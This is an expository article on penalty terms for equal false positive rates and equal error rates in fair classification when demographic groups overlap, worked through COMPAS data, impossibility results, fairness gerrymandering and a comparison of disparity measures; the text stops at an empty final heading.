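# Equal false positive rates and equal error rates as penalty terms when demographic groups overlap

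## Error rates, overlapping groups and penalty terms

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, for example by predicting whether or not a defendant will reoffend. Any classifier makes mistakes, and it may make more of them, or more of the damaging kind, for some groups of people than for others. Researchers in fair machine learning have therefore developed ways to train a classifier so that its error rates are similar across demographic groups. One of the simplest is to add a penalty term that grows as the groups' error rates move apart. Training then minimizes this term together with the errors.

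Such a penalty term is easy to interpret when it covers two groups with no members in common. But everyone has a sex, an age and an ethnicity, so a penalty over women, people under 40 and ethnic minorities covers groups that share many members. It is then harder to say what the term measures, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, then mark the case positive if the score passes a threshold. COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) counts every score above 4 as positive, meaning a prediction of reoffending, and compares the predictions with new arrests over the next two years.

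Two possible decisions and two possible true labels give four outcomes:

| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score (true negatives) | 2,681 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score (false positives) | 1,282 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score (false negatives) | 1,216 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score (true positives) | 2,035 | 1,369 | 505 |
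| False positive rate | 32.3% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Group error rate | 34.6% | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 51.4% | 39.4% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share marked positive among people whose true label is negative. For Black defendants that is 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share marked negative among people whose true label is positive, here 532 out of 1,901. The group error rate divides both kinds of mistake by everyone in the group (1,337 out of 3,696), and the base rate is the share of the group whose true label is positive. One identity ties the four together:

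group error rate = (1 − base rate) × FPR + base rate × FNR

If two groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their error rates will differ unless the false positive rate equals the false negative rate.

The choice of threshold also affects the gap in error rates between groups. A higher threshold marks fewer people positive, which tends to lower the FPR and raise the FNR, but the size of these changes can differ by group. With the threshold at 5, Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. When ProPublica raised the threshold to 8, they were three times as likely.

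Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a flaw in these counts. ProPublica had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had a new arrest and dropped them if they had none, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Removing the extra people with new arrests does not change the FPR, which uses only people with negative labels, and Barenstein found that the FNR and overall accuracy barely changed. A deeper problem is that the label records new arrests, while a court wants to know about new crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, review evidence that American police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same offence. Every rate in the table measures disagreement with the recorded label, so a method that equalises these rates inherits any bias in the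 label.

### What it means to ask for equal errors

Equal false positive rates (FPR) require the classifier to mark positive the same share of people whose true label is negative in every group. Equal false negative rates (FNR) require it to mark negative the same share of people whose true label is positive in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the two together "equalized odds". Where the positive label is the desirable one, such as repaying a loan, they call equal FNR alone "equal opportunity", which means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in every group.

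Equal group error rates are a separate requirement. The similar-sounding "error rate balance" is the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's term for equalized odds, not for equal group error rates, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) list "overall accuracy equality" as a different criterion, which does mean equal group error rates.

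In the COMPAS table, the error rates of Black and white defendants differ by only about 3 percentage points, but their FPRs differ by 21 points and their FNRs by 20. The FPR and FNR gaps run in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel in the total error rate. Someone who looked only at group error rates would think the tool treats the two groups almost equally.

A perfect classifier meets all of these criteria, but a useless one can meet some of them. A rule that marks nobody positive has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1 in every group, and Hardt and colleagues point out that such a constant rule trivially satisfies equalized odds. Its error rate in each group is that group's base rate, so error rates are unequal wherever base rates differ.

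### Who bears each mistake

In bail decisions, a false positive harms a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble and who may now await trial in jail. A false negative harms the victim of a crime that a released defendant goes on to commit. This difference underlies a common objection that fairness requirements in criminal justice harm the public. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the objection, largely because the errors concern arrests. They add that in mortgage lending, the lender pays for false positives.

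In lending, if "positive" means "would repay", a false positive is a loan that ends in default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models lending on the basis that a default lowers the borrower's credit score as well as the bank's profit, so a group that receives more loans can end up worse off. A false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Such refusals are hard to count because a lender does not observe whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

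The labels can also be reversed. Agarwal and colleagues describe the lending task as predicting default. If default is the positive label, refusing a good borrower is a false positive, so requiring equal false positive rates protects people who would repay, whereas under the earlier labeling it concerned people who would default. The moral meaning of "equal false positive rates" therefore depends on which label is positive.

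In comment moderation, a false positive removes a harmless comment, while a false negative leaves abuse up where its targets can see it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems, with the older Perspective API as a baseline, on 300 posts containing slurs that the insulted communities sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. None of the systems agreed reliably with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

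An unequal FPR does not by itself show that a classifier treats similar cases differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one language model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements concerning Black people, against at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements were reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark included only for certain groups. When the wording was the same across groups, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero. Such a model still harms the writers it silences, but the remedy may be different.

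### How groups come to overlap

The Black and white defendants in the table are separate groups, but both overlap with the group of women. In a slightly smaller sample of 6,172 defendants, ProPublica counted 4,997 men and 1,175 women. The same sample included 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. A 23-year-old Black woman is counted among women, Black defendants and defendants under 25, so one mistake about her raises an error rate in all three groups.

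How many groups there are depends on how one combines the attributes. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, set out several families. For M yes-or-no attributes the sizes are:

| Family | What defines a group | Number of groups | With M = 5 | Groups containing any one person, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal groups | a value of one attribute | 2M | 10 | 5 |
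| Cells | a value of every attribute | 2^M | 32 | 1 |
| Groups from any subset | values of any chosen attributes | 3^M | 243 | 32 |

The 3 in the last row comes from the three options for each attribute: require a yes, require a no, or leave it open. That family contains all the marginal groups, all the cells, and everything in between, such as women under 40 of any ethnicity. It also contains the whole population, which is the group that leaves every attribute open.

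There are more groups when attributes have more than two values. ProPublica's data include two sexes, three age bands and six racial categories. These give 11 marginal groups (2 + 3 + 6), 36 cells (2 × 3 × 6) and 84 groups defined by any subset of the attributes (3 × 4 × 7).

Yang and colleagues call the marginal groups "independent", whereas *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls them "marginal" and contrasts them with intersections such as white women older than 60. Which family of groups is used matters because rates can be equal across the marginal groups and still differ across their intersections.

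### Penalties and constraints

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on the training examples. The most direct loss is the share of examples it gets wrong. Programmers usually minimise a smoother loss instead, because a yes-or-no decision is a step function and has no useful gradient.

With a penalty term, training minimises the loss plus a weight times the disparity between groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, write such an objective for lending as (1 − λ) times the lender's loss plus λ times the unfairness, with λ from 0 to 1. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) includes an objective that adds error-rate disparities for several patient groups to a standard loss.

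With a constraint instead of a penalty, training minimizes the loss among classifiers whose disparity stays below a given tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, require each group's FPR and FNR to lie within a tolerance of the rates for the whole population.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that a penalty weight sets how much accuracy to trade for a reduction in disparity, but developers only discover the resulting disparity after training. A developer who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement, yet the change can look like routine tuning. A stated tolerance for disparity makes it easier to hold the developer to account, because other people can check whether the classifier meets it. *Position* limits this argument to requirements that must not be traded away, and accepts that a penalty may be the better tool when equal rates are one aim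 among several.

### The 2018 formulation

Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018), in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, study penalties on the error rates of K groups that may overlap. The objective can be almost any continuous function of those error rates. Their main result is that, for a small fixed number of groups, an algorithm that minimises ordinary average loss can also approximately minimise such an objective when it is called repeatedly with different weights on the groups. A constraint can be handled in the same way by adding a large penalty for any excess over the tolerance.

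Fairness demands appear in the paper as examples of what the method can handle. For equal FPR they suggest a sum of pairwise gaps,

Σ |FPR_k − FPR_k′|, over all pairs of groups k and k′,

or else a maximum over deviations from the mean,

max |FPR_k − mean FPR|, over all groups k.

For equal group error rates, Alabi and colleagues again suggest the sum of pairwise gaps, with error rates in place of FPRs. The whole suggestion is two sentences long, and they do not specify whether "the mean" is the population rate, which weights each person equally, or the average of the group rates, which weights each group equally. They also leave the choice of groups to the user, though they mention that one can create a group for every combination of attributes.

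On the COMPAS table, with Black and white defendants as the only groups, the pairwise gap is 0.21 for FPR and 0.03 for group error rates. The error-rate gap is small despite two large underlying disparities. Suppose a developer trains a new classifier with an FPR penalty over the ten marginal groups of five attributes, and the penalty term comes out close to zero. This shows that the ten FPRs nearly coincide on the training data, as they also would for a rule that marked nobody positive. It does not show that FPRs are similar across the 32 cells formed by combining the attributes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy coarse constraints and still violate fairness on the intersections, and that in small subgroups the uncertainty of an estimate can exceed the disparity it is meant to measure.

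## What equal rates imply when people belong to several groups

The identity from the previous section describes one group at a time. With b for the group's base rate, it reads:

group error rate = (1 − b) × FPR + b × FNR

The two terms count the mistakes on the group's negative and positive labels, whatever other groups those people belong to, so the identity also holds for groups that share members. Alabi and colleagues use it in that setting. They point out that if one knows how many positive and negative labels each group has, one can compute the group's other rates from its FPR and FNR, including precision (the share of people marked positive who have a positive label) and recall (the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier marks positive). The paper's formulas swap these two names, giving 1 − FNR, which is recall, as precision, and precision as recall. The F1 score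 is still correct because it combines the two symmetrically.

### Equal error rates and equal false positive rates are different demands

Two groups can have the same error rate and very different mistakes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 10% |
| FNR | 20% | 60% |
| Group error rate | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 20% = 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% |

A penalty on the gap in group error rates is zero here. If a positive label means "would repay", the lender still turns away 60% of the good borrowers in group B but only 20% of those in group A.

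Conversely, equal FPRs and equal FNRs generally leave the error rates unequal when base rates differ. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's gives the size of the difference:

difference in error rates = (difference in base rates) × (FNR − FPR)

In the COMPAS data, the base rates of Black and white defendants differ by 12 percentage points. If both groups had the overall FPR of 32.3% and the overall FNR of 37.4%, their error rates would be only 0.6 points apart, because the FPR and FNR are close together. If a much higher threshold gave both groups an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 75%, their error rates would be 8.4 points apart.

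When base rates differ between groups, penalising gaps in all three rates at once pulls the FPR and the FNR towards each other, and there may be no good reason to want them equal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for criminal risk assessment in which a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. A court that accepted such estimates would want a lower FNR than FPR, and so would have to tolerate unequal error rates across groups.

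### The impossibility results

Equal FPR and equal FNR can hold together whatever the base rates are. The best-known conflict appears when one also asks for equal precision, so that being marked positive means the same thing in every group. Chouldechova's argument is short. False positives make up a share (1 − b) × FPR of the group, and true positives a share b × (1 − FNR). Precision fixes the ratio between these two shares, which gives:

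FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The only exceptions are classifiers that make no false positives or find no true positives. For example, with a precision of 60%, an FNR of 40% and base rates of 51% and 39%, the FPRs are 42% and 26%. Chouldechova found that COMPAS had roughly equal precision for Black and white defendants at the disputed thresholds, so some gap in FPR or FNR was unavoidable.

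Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 should have a positive label. The other two are balance conditions, which generalise equal FPR and equal FNR. They require people with negative labels to have the same average score in both groups, and people with positive labels to do so too. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of those two cases.

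Equal error rates can also conflict with marking the same share of each group positive. If two groups have the same FPR and the same FNR, the shares marked positive differ by the difference in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). That last factor measures how informative the classifier is, and it is zero for a classifier that guesses. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result to approximately equal rates. For a base-rate difference of 12 points and an informativeness of 0.30, its bound implies that the gap in shares marked positive and the larger of the FPR and FNR gaps must add up to at least 3.6 points. This restriction is fairly mild, and it gets tighter as base rates move apart.

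Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They varied FPR, FNR and precision in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that kept two groups within a given tolerance of each other. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they still found many combinations when base rates differed by up to about 20 points.

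Bell and colleagues give an exact formula for the case where group error rates replace precision. If the base rates differ by d, and the gaps in FPR, FNR and error rate must each stay within a tolerance γ, the fraction of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR that qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². This is the area of a band around the line where FNR equals FPR. When d is 20 points, 75% of the pairs qualify at a tolerance of 5 points and 19% at a tolerance of 1 point.

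These counts are weaker evidence than they appear because they include any rates that are arithmetically consistent, whether or not the available features could support a classifier with those rates. Half of the band consists of classifiers that do worse than guessing. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, but their search could use the true labels to decide whom to select, so it can show that a suitable selection exists but not that a training algorithm could find it. Even with the true labels, the search failed in some cases. For a German test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no selection size met the requirements. Every size met them for a mathematics test where women and men had nearly equal base rates.

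The tolerance reply is therefore reasonable when base rates differ modestly. It is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, since a tolerance of 5 points is loose when base rates are only 10 points apart. But when groups overlap, the base rate of a marginal group lies between the base rates of its cells, as Bell and colleagues show. Base rates therefore differ at least as much across cells as across marginal groups, and usually more, which leaves fewer feasible combinations.

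Another reply is that base rates may not be fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who choose how to behave in response to the classification rule, and constructs cases in which FPR, FNR and precision are all equal across groups that differ substantially. This may be useful to a tax authority whose audits deter evasion, but it is less useful with a fixed training set, where the labels have already been recorded.

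### Marginal rates are averages over cells

All these results concern groups that someone has already chosen. When people belong to several groups, equal rates across the chosen groups can hide large differences inside them. Consider 1,000 people with negative labels, whom a classifier wrongly marks positive as follows:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
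| Men | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
| Both sexes | 70 of 500 (14%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The four marginal groups have FPRs between 13.3% and 15%, so a penalty on the gaps between them would be small however the gaps were combined. Yet the FPR for women under 40 is 30%, three times the rate for older women or younger men.

A group's marginal rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. A quarter of the women with negative labels are under 40, and their FPR is 30%. The rest have an FPR of 10%, so the FPR for all women is ¼ × 30% + ¾ × 10% = 15%. The high rate is offset because it occurs in the smaller cell and gets less weight. The weights are each cell's share of the group's negative labels for FPR, of its positive labels for FNR, and of its people for error rates.

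Reducing the penalty to zero does not necessarily help women under 40. Suppose the classifier made four fewer false positives among women 40 and over, and four more among men 40 and over. All four marginal FPRs would be exactly 14%, but women under 40 would still have an FPR of 30%, and the largest gap between cells would grow from 20 to 21.3 percentage points.

Five yes-or-no attributes give 32 cell rates, but equality across the marginal groups imposes only five equations, one per attribute. That leaves 27 degrees of freedom. One is the overall level of the FPR, and the other 26 are ways for cells to differ without affecting the marginal gaps. With two attributes, the only such way is to raise the rates in two diagonally opposite cells of the table and lower them in the other two.

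A group's average FPR also depends on who is in it. If the number of women under 40 with negative labels doubled to 200 and each cell's FPR stayed the same, the women's FPR would rise from 15% to 18%. Marginal rates that are equal in training can therefore become unequal in a population with a different mix of ages, whereas equal cell rates would stay equal.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, half of a population is black and half white, half of each race is male, and the true labels are independent of race and gender. The classifier marks only black men and white women positive. Its FPR is 50% for men, women, black people and white people. But it is 100% for black men and white women and 0% for black women and white men,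 which is the largest possible gap.

This result can occur without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets, and an example by Yang and colleagues suggests why. The example requires equal shares of positive decisions, which is simpler than requiring equal error rates, but the incentive is similar. Each of three independent yes-or-no attributes is slightly more common among people with positive labels, so 86.4% of people with all three have a positive label, compared with 25.6% of people with none.

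If every cell must receive the same share of positive decisions, an optimal classifier marks 38.4% of each cell positive and has an error rate of 14.8%. If only the marginal groups must have equal shares, the error rate falls to 10%. An optimal classifier then marks as positive 46.4% of people with all three attributes and 65.6% of people with none. The people most likely to have a positive label are therefore marked positive less often than the people least likely to have one, although every marginal group receives exactly 50%.

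In this example, gerrymandering meets the requirement with the least error. The classifier departs from the true labels in only two of the eight cells, which is enough to balance all six marginal groups. Minimising error plus a marginal penalty therefore favours such a solution if the algorithm's class of classifiers contains one.

### What equal cells guarantee

Conversely, if every cell has the same FPR, every marginal group has that FPR too, because a group's FPR is a weighted average of its cells' FPRs. Yang and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 extends this to any measure of unfairness that is quasi-convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average never exceeds the largest of its values at the things averaged. If such a measure is within its limit in every cell, it is within the limit in every group defined by the same attributes.

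If the false positive rate (FPR) of every cell (a group defined by one value of each attribute) is within 2 percentage points of the population rate, the FPR of every marginal group is too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) derives the case of exactly equal rates from the law of total probability, and notes that the result also covers groups defined by any subset of the attributes.

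The guarantee holds only if every cell is included. Developers often leave out cells with too few people to give a reliable rate, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, warn that equal rates in the remaining cells then no longer ensure equal rates in the marginal groups. In the table above, suppose a developer dropped women under 40 and brought the FPR in each of the other three cells to 10%. Women as a whole would have an FPR of 15%, and men 10%. Kim and colleagues therefore apply their fairness requirement to the marginal groups as well as to the cells that are large enough.

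Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, found a case in which equal marginal rates do limit the disparity between cells. The attributes must be independent of one another, both in the population and among people who received the same prediction. The largest ratio between the rates of two cells is then at most the product of the largest ratios for the separate attributes. Disparities can still build up, since with five attributes and a ratio of 1.1 for each, the rates of two cells could differ by a factor of 1.6.

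The condition on predictions rules out the example of Kearns and colleagues. Race and sex are independent in that population, but not among the people whom the classifier marks positive, where every man is black and every woman is white. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never satisfy both conditions, so a developer cannot assume that small marginal gaps mean small gaps between cells.

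Even when rates are equal across the four cells of sex and age, they can still differ between ethnic groups within a cell, because each cell's rate is an average. Requiring equal rates for every conceivable group is not a solution. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong. Someone has to decide which attributes and combinations matter, and searching through a large family of such groups is itself a hard computational problem.

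### Classifiers that equalise rates by ignoring people

A classifier that uses no information about anyone can satisfy these criteria in every group, including every cell. If it marks each person positive with the same probability q, its FPR is q and its FNR is 1 − q in any group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) calls such classifiers trivial. They form a diagonal line on a plot of FPR against FNR, and any classifier above the line is worse than random because some trivial classifier has both a lower FPR and a lower FNR.

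The error rate of a trivial classifier is q + b × (1 − 2q), by the identity. If q is 0, the classifier is the rule from the previous section that marks nobody positive, and its error rates still differ between groups with different base rates. If q is one half, the classifier is a coin flip, and its error rate is 50% in every group, whatever the base rate. The penalties on gaps in FPR, FNR and error rate are then all zero.

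The accuracy term in the training loss normally keeps an algorithm away from these solutions, but a large penalty weight can push it part of the way there. Matsui Smola and Smola consider a classifier that replaces a random fraction of its decisions with a constant one. This shrinks every gap in FPR and FNR, along with the classifier's informativeness, by the same proportion. In the table of 1,000 people, replacing half of the decisions with "negative" would cut the FPR of women under 40 from 30% to 15%, and that of older women from 10% to 5%. The gap halves, but the younger women's rate is still three times as high, and the classifier misses many more of the people with positive labels. A fall in the penalty term is therefore hard to interpret without the overall FPR and FNR.

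Sometimes the only way to equalise rates exactly is a constant rule, which makes the same decision for everyone. In a stylised lending example by Alabi and colleagues, the lender can treat women and men exactly equally only by rejecting every loan. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this when false negative rates must be equal. Roughly, the condition is that changing the constant decision for some people lowers the error, and changing it for others can restore equality.

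Real data seem to allow more informative decisions under equal rates, at least with two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the most informative decision rules with exactly equal FPR and FNR on three datasets, including COMPAS, using a separate randomised threshold for each group. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, decisions for the group that was harder to predict were as informative as any threshold on the same score could make them. Equalising the rates made decisions less informative only for the group that was easier to predict.

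## Maximum deviation from the mean compared with pairwise gaps

A penalty term has to combine the groups' rates into a single number. Alabi and colleagues suggest two measures for FPR, the sum of pairwise gaps and the largest deviation from the mean, which can rank two unequal classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier gives four groups FPRs of 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 26%, 26%, 10% and 10%. The first classifier has a smaller sum of gaps than the second (0.60 against 0.64) but a larger maximum deviation from the mean (0.15 against 0.08).

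### The measures and who uses them

The table applies seven measures to the worked example from the previous section, in which 1,000 people have negative labels and the population rate is 14%. The marginal FPRs range only from 13.3% to 15%, but the cell FPRs are 30% for women under 40, 20% for men 40 and over, and 10% for the other two cells.

| Measure | Definition | Marginal groups | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
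| Largest pairwise gap, R | highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| Sum of gaps, S | total of the gaps over all pairs, each pair counted once | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| Largest deviation from the mean, D | largest distance between a group's rate and the mean of group rates | 0.009 | 0.125 |
| Largest deviation from the population rate | the same, with the population rate in place of the mean | 0.010 | 0.16 |
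| Squared deviations | sum of the squared distances from the mean of group rates | 0.00014 | 0.0275 |
| Largest gap to outsiders | largest distance between a group's rate and the rate of everyone outside it | 0.017 | 0.178 |
| Ratio | highest rate divided by lowest rate | 1.13 | 3 |

Every measure is larger for the cells, so no choice of measure can make up for a poor choice of groups.

Published methods use different measures. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the population rate, using one constraint against rates that are too high and another against rates that are too low. Kearns and colleagues also start from the population rate but multiply each deviation by a measure of the group's size. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, divide each group's rate by the population rate and penalise how far the result is from 1. SAFER, the training method in *Overcoming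 the Resolution Limit*, takes the gap between each group and everyone outside it, subtracts an allowance for sampling noise and averages the remainder over the groups. As a baseline, the same paper uses a simpler penalty, the average squared gap between each group and everyone outside it.

Software toolkits also use different measures. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022), Microsoft's Fairlearn reports the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use an index of economic inequality. Lum and colleagues also show that such measures tend to be too high when groups are small.

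### How far the measures can differ

For any K rates, the largest deviation from the mean and the largest pairwise gap obey

R/2 ≤ D ≤ (K − 1)R/K.

The lower limit holds because the mean lies between the highest and lowest rates. Its distances from those two rates add up to R, so the larger distance is at least R/2. The upper limit holds because a group's deviation from the mean is the average of its differences from all K groups, including a difference of zero from itself. The other K − 1 differences are at most R each, so the average is at most (K − 1)R/K.

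With two groups, both limits equal R/2, so D is always half of R. With more groups, D is close to R/2 if the groups split evenly between two levels, and close to R if one group is far from all the others. For the four cells, the limits are 0.10 and 0.15, and D is 0.125.

If no group may deviate from the mean by more than 5 percentage points, two groups can still be 10 points apart, with one 5 points above the mean and the other 5 below. Likewise, the constraints of Agarwal and colleagues, which limit deviations from the population rate, permit a pairwise gap of up to twice their tolerance. A regulator who wanted no two groups to be more than 5 points apart would have to set that tolerance at 2.5 points.

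The sum of gaps has limits of its own:

(K − 1)R ≤ S ≤ ⌊K²/4⌋R,

where the brackets mean rounding down. To see the lower limit, take the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The gap between them is R, and for each of the other K − 2 groups, the gaps to these two also add up to R. That makes (K − 1)R, and any gaps among the other groups add to it. For the upper limit, put the rates in order and consider the step from the rate ranked j to the next one up. This step forms part of the gap for every pair with one group below it and one above it, and there are j(K − j) such pairs. That number never exceeds ⌊K²/4⌋, and the steps together add up to R.

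With ten groups, the sum of the pairwise gaps, S, can be anywhere from 9 to 25 times the largest gap, R, so S is hard to interpret without knowing the number of groups. Dividing S by the number of pairs makes values easier to compare, but the average can hide a single badly treated group. Suppose one of 32 cells has an FPR of 30% and the other 31 have 10%. Only 31 of the 496 pairs include the unusual cell, so the average gap is 1.25 percentage points, while R is 20 points and the largest deviation from the mean, D, is 19.4 points.

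The sum of the squared gaps over all pairs is always K times the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, so with squares it doesn't matter which of the two is used, apart from this constant factor. For the four cells, the sums are 0.11 and 0.0275.

### What overlap changes

If the groups are cells, the population rate is a weighted average of their rates, so cells with equal rates all have the population rate. Overlapping groups can have equal rates that differ from the population rate.

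Suppose a third of the people with negative labels are only in group A, a third are only in group B, and a third are in both. The classifier wrongly marks all the people who are in both as positive and makes no other false positives. They make up half of the people with negative labels in each group, so A and B each have an FPR of 50%. The pairwise gap and each group's deviation from the mean of the group rates are both zero. But the population FPR is one third, so both groups are about 17 percentage points above it.

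Requiring every group to match the population rate is therefore stricter than requiring the groups to match one another. Alabi and colleagues leave open which mean to use, and the choice affects the penalty. In this example, the penalty would be zero if based on the mean of group rates and 0.17 if based on the population rate.

The pairwise gap doesn't reveal the problem because the list of groups includes A and B but not the people outside each one. The people outside A, who are all in B, have an FPR of zero as a group. Adding them to the list would raise the largest gap to 50 points. When a list contains every value of an attribute, such as both women and men, the population rate lies between the rates of those groups, so if the group rates are equal, they also match the population rate. The problem can arise when a developer lists only the groups that seem to need protection, such as women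 and ethnic minorities.

Overlap also makes pairwise gaps harder to interpret. Women and people under 40 both include women under 40, so the gap between the two groups partly compares those women with themselves. If two groups have the same number of negative labels and share 90% of them, their FPRs cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points for any classifier. Five yes-or-no attributes define ten marginal groups, and 40 of the 45 pairs of these groups can share members. In the worked example, four of the six pairs overlap and contribute two thirds of S.

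Buyl and colleagues compare each group with the population rate, which avoids comparing overlapping groups with one another. They allow several attributes at once but point out that their separate constraints on "black" and "woman" do not cover black women.

### Comparing a group with everyone outside it

The population also includes the group that a developer wants to compare with it. This makes deviations from the population rate smaller than one might expect, especially for large groups. Let q be the group's share of all negative labels. The population FPR is then q times the group's FPR plus (1 − q) times the FPR of everyone else, so

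deviation from the population rate = (1 − q) × gap to everyone outside the group.

In the COMPAS data, the FPR is 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for all other defendants, a gap of 22.8 points. Black defendants make up 45% of the defendants with negative labels, so their FPR deviates from the population rate by only 55% of the gap, or 12.5 points.

If a group has 90% of the negative labels and its false positive rate differs from everyone else's by 20 points, it deviates from the mean by only 2 points. The people with the other 10% of the negative labels deviate by 18 points, so the disparity still shows up in a measure that includes them as a group. SAFER compares each group with the people outside it, which gives a gap of 20 points for both groups. In the example of A and B, the same comparison gives a gap of 50 points for each group, so it also shows that disparity.

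### Weighting by group size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation from the population false positive rate by the share of all people who are in the group and have a negative label, and require the product to stay below a tolerance.

Suppose the worked example has 2,000 people, half of them with negative labels. Women under 40 with negative labels are then 5% of all people, and their FPR is 16 points above the population rate, which gives a score of 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008. Men under 40 have the same score, although their FPR is only 4 points below the population rate, because there are four times as many of them. The other two cells score 0.006. All four cells are within a tolerance of 0.01, even though women under 40 have more than twice the population FPR.

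At the population rate, 14 women under 40 would be false positives instead of 30. The 16 extra mistakes, divided by 2,000 people, give the score of 0.008. Men under 40 have 16 fewer false positives than they would at the population rate. The score therefore reflects how many more or fewer false positives a group has than it would at the population rate, regardless of how large that difference is relative to the group's size.

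By the identity for outsiders, the score also equals the overall share of negative labels times q(1 − q) times the gap between the group and everyone outside it, where q is the group's share of the negative labels. A group and its complement therefore always have the same score. For a given gap, the score is highest when the group has half of the negative labels.

The argument for this weighting is that a rate based on a handful of people can be high by chance, and a large family of groups will contain many such rates. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider it necessary to be able to ignore very small groups. They prove that, with a large enough dataset, the measured score is close to the true score for every group in a suitably limited family at once, regardless of each group's size.

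However, the weighting also discounts disparities that are not due to chance. With 100 negative labels, the standard error of an FPR of 30% is about 4.6 points, so the deviation of 16 points for women under 40 is more than three standard errors. If the dataset were a thousand times larger, the uncertainty would almost vanish, but the score would still be 0.008. The statistical argument supports an allowance that shrinks as data accumulate, as SAFER's does. But SAFER also does little to reduce a real disparity in a small group if the disparity is within the allowance.

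Under a tolerance of 0.01, a group with 20 negative labels among 2,000 people would pass even if the classifier marked all 20 positive. A stricter tolerance protects small groups only by requiring nearly equal rates for large ones. The tolerance would have to be 0.001 to keep women under 40 within 2 points of the population rate, and this would keep men under 40 within half a point. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving small groups out of an analysis can further marginalise already marginalised people. A developer who uses size weighting for statistical reasons should therefore also report the unweighted rates of small groups, with their uncertainty.

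### Differences and ratios

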